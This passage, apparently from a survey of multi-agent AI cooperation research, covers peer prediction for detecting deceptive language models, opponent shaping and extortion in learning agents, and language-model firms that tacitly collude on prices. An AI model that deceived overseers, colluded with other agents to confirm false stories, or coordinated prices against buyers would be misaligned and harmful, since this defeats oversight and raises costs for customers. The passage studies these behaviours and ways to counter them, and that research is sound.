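These payments are related to peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 for eliciting honest ratings when nobody can check the truth. It rewards a report for helping to predict what another agent will report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one agent's answer Aₜ before and after seeing another agent's answer Aₛ. The second agent scores

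$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

Suppose two agents each inspect a seller that is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and each inspection is right 80% of the time. The inspections agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Using base-2 logarithms, a report that matches the other agent's scores log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.44, and one that doesn't scores log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.64. If the other agent is honest, the average scores are:

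| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.10 |
| Always say "reliable" | −0.10 |
| Report the opposite | −0.30 |

If both agents always say "reliable" and the expert keeps using the same probabilities, each agent scores 0.44 every time. If the expert's probabilities accounted for this strategy, it would predict the second answer with certainty before seeing the first, so both agents would score zero.

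Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives an agent a higher payoff than honesty does if the experts and agents share the same prior beliefs. A large and diverse pool can make up for differing beliefs. However, *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns that in the original method, uninformative equilibria can have payoffs at least as high as honest ones. The method also requires agents' observations to be related, since otherwise one agent's honest report can't help predict the other's.

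Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In a separate test, judges did worse than chance at recognising deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times.

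The deceptive answers came from models instructed to lie, and the retraining used a fixed set of answers, so the retrained model had little chance to discover false answers that score well. The theorems cover an agent that lies alone, and collusion remains an open problem. For example, the three accounts that vouched for a fictitious audit in Microsoft Research's test could have earned high scores by confirming one another's story.

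### How extortion turns into cooperation

Payments and scores require someone to administer them. Agents that shape each other can sometimes learn to cooperate without such an authority, as pairs of LOLA agents did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens in three steps.

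A shaper that trains against naive learners learns to extort them into cooperating while it keeps the larger share of the reward, even if it starts out always defecting.

Second, two extorters that train against each other become cooperative. The extorter described earlier always defects after a defection and cooperates with probability 5/7 after cooperation. When two copies meet, each is in the position of the extorted learner, so each gains by cooperating more often. If both raise their probability from 5/7 to 1, they are playing tit-for-tat, and they keep cooperating as long as both start by cooperating.

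Third, the population has to contain both naive learners and shapers. Naive learners give a shaper a reason to move from defection to extortion, and other shapers then give it a reason to move from extortion to cooperation. Over 32 random seeds, mixed groups learned to cooperate. Shaper-only groups stayed at mutual defection because no agent could watch another learn, so none discovered that its behaviour could change a partner's.

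LOLA's update combines the pressure to extort naive learners with the pressure to cooperate with other shapers. Each agent simulates its opponent as a naive learner, starting from the opponent's current policy, which is that of another shaper. With a few simulated steps, the simulated opponent still resembles a shaper, and the agents cooperate. With many steps, it becomes an ordinary naive learner, and both agents try to extort each other and do badly. To confirm this, Meulemans and colleagues trained a new naive learner against an agent that had looked 20 steps ahead, and the agent extorted the learner.

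They also tested neural networks in a game where two agents pick apples, which grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Either agent can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Shapers trained in a mixed group divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by earlier methods, and zapped each other less. The shapers left more of the cleaning to naive partners, but those partners still earned more than they did beside agents trained by the earlier methods.

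### Cooperation between agents that adapt as they play

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that developers don't have to build separate shapers and naive learners. Their agents play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, using networks that read the whole game so far. Each learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Each fixed strategy has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agent isn't told which kind of opponent it faces.

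The researchers used a standard reinforcement-learning method, A2C, and a new one, PPI, whose agents learn to predict the course of a game and simulate 15 rounds ahead before each move. They ran each training arrangement with ten random seeds. Both methods produced the same pattern.

| Training arrangement | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Mixed opponents, not identified | Cooperation |
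| Mixed opponents, identified at the start | Mutual defection |
| Learning agents only | Mutual defection |

To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. Agents that trained only against the fixed strategies learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best response, which is a form of in-context learning. They then froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. The new agent earned about 0.9 a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C, while mutual cooperation would give each player 1. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative.

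In the mixed group, each agent is therefore a naive learner within a game and a shaper across games. This explains why identifying the opponents ruined cooperation. The agents received each fixed opponent's exact strategy, so they no longer had to adapt during the game, and a shaper can't influence an agent that doesn't adapt. Removing the fixed strategies also removed the need to adapt. For PPI, that test also changed the initial training data, but A2C had the same result without that change.

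The last stage was less reliable than the mixed training. With some random seeds, pairs of A2C extorters began to cooperate but later returned to mutual defection.

### Steering by a designer

A designer can also train an agent to steer others for their own benefit. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) does this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, participants learn to respond to a "mechanism" agent whose policy stays fixed. In the outer loop, the mechanism changes its policy to increase its total reward over the participants' whole learning process, and the inner loop restarts with new participants.

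The mechanism's goal determines whether the steering is benevolent. In 12 two-player games, its goal was its own reward. It did about as well as the best simple strategy in 11 of them and much better in the prisoner's dilemma. In another game, its goal was the participants' average welfare. Four participants chose how much of their money to put into a common pool, the pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism divided it among them.

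If the mechanism shares the pool equally, a participant who contributes 1 gets back only 0.4, although the group gains 0.6. Sharing in proportion to contributions removes this loss, since each participant gets back 1.6 for every 1 contributed. The trained mechanism still did better than both rules when the participants were artificial learners, presumably by getting them to contribute sooner.

It also did best with people, in an experiment where 236 groups of four played ten rounds under each rule. But many participants dropped out, and the computer played randomly in their place. Balaguer and colleagues removed these random moves, 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but the remaining players had still been reacting to them.

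In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) studied a larger problem, using a 100-year simulation with five companies and three investors. A company that spends money on reducing climate risk pays the full cost, but every company benefits. The researchers compared agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which gives weight to other agents' gains, with agents trained with PPO, a standard method.

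The Advantage Alignment agents produced the most total wealth, even compared with PPO agents that received extra rewards for green investment. They reduced climate risk to the lowest possible level, 0.48, with less spending, because they invested in reducing it mainly when it was rising. They also spread investment more evenly across companies. PPO agents rewarded directly for everyone's total gains failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors.

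This result is limited evidence about real companies. Under the simulation's original settings, private and collective interests barely conflicted, so Duque and colleagues made spending on climate risk 70 times as effective. All the companies shared one trained policy and all the investors another, which real competitors would not do. Some of the cooperation may also come from an estimation error. Early in training, agents tend to underestimate their future rewards, and in Advantage Alignment this has the side effect of giving other agents' gains more weight.

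### What this cooperation depends on

Most of the evidence that shaping produces cooperation comes from the prisoner's dilemma. The apple game and the climate simulation are richer, but in both the researchers controlled how every agent learned. A company that deploys a trading or purchasing agent can't control which other agents it meets.

The mechanism also relies on agents being exploitable. Weis and colleagues' agents came to cooperate because each adapted in ways another could exploit. In their second stage, where only one side was shaping, the frozen agent was exploited. A developer could protect an agent by making it ignore its partner's behaviour, but then the partner would have no reason to cooperate. An agent that cooperates only with those that cooperate back avoids both problems. Training through mutual extortion can produce such an agent, but it may be easy to exploit during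 that training.

Even stable cooperation can be harmful, as when sellers stop undercutting each other and their customers pay more. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had language models set prices for four competing firms. The models couldn't communicate, and they were told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. The competitive price is 1.33, and the price that maximises the firms' joint profit is 2.05. At the higher price, 24% of potential customers buy nothing, compared with 2% at the lower one.

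Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the firms captured when all four used the same model.

| Model | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT firms' prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so customers were no better off. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion. Gemini tended to pull prices up in mixed markets, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. These were each company's cheapest models, with reasoning set to the minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

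Agents' own rewards are therefore not enough to judge a training method that makes them better at cooperating. Higher rewards for every agent are a good sign in the apple game, where only the players are affected, but in a market this measure leaves out the effect on buyers.

### Public rules, shared logs and verified identity

Telling agents not to collude may have little effect. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with enforced rules in a simulated market where two firms run by language models chose how much of several products to make. Such firms can collude by dividing the products between them, so each faces less competition.

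Under the enforced rules, the firms could read a public document that listed the permitted states, the penalties and the ways to return to good standing. One program checked market results for signs of collusion, and another applied the penalties. The system recorded every step in a log that could be added to but not changed. The system didn't alter the firms' decisions, so any improvement had to come from their response to the rules and penalties.

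| | Average collusion level | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% of runs |
| Enforced rules | 1.8 | 5.6% of runs |

Each condition had 90 runs, and the written ban alone brought no reliable improvement. This is good evidence that enforcement matters more than instructions. But both the enforcement system and the researchers' measures relied on market results, such as specialisation and concentration, to detect collusion, so both might have missed firms that learned to collude less visibly.

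Penalties also need to follow the agent that misbehaved. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to give each agent a permanent cryptographic identity and a tamper-proof record of its activity. This would make it harder for an agent to abandon a bad reputation. If each identity also had to belong to a different verified operator, one attacker could no longer pose as three independent witnesses.

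Letting agents identify their partners can reduce cooperation when they see little of each partner's past behaviour. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), 32 learning agents chose partners for the prisoner's dilemma. When agents saw a partner's identity and only its last move, fewer than 30% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. Defectors could recognise the agents that always cooperated and avoid the ones that retaliated. When agents saw a partner's identity and its last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, which was not significantly different from the results without identities. Adding identity never clearly improved cooperation in this experiment.
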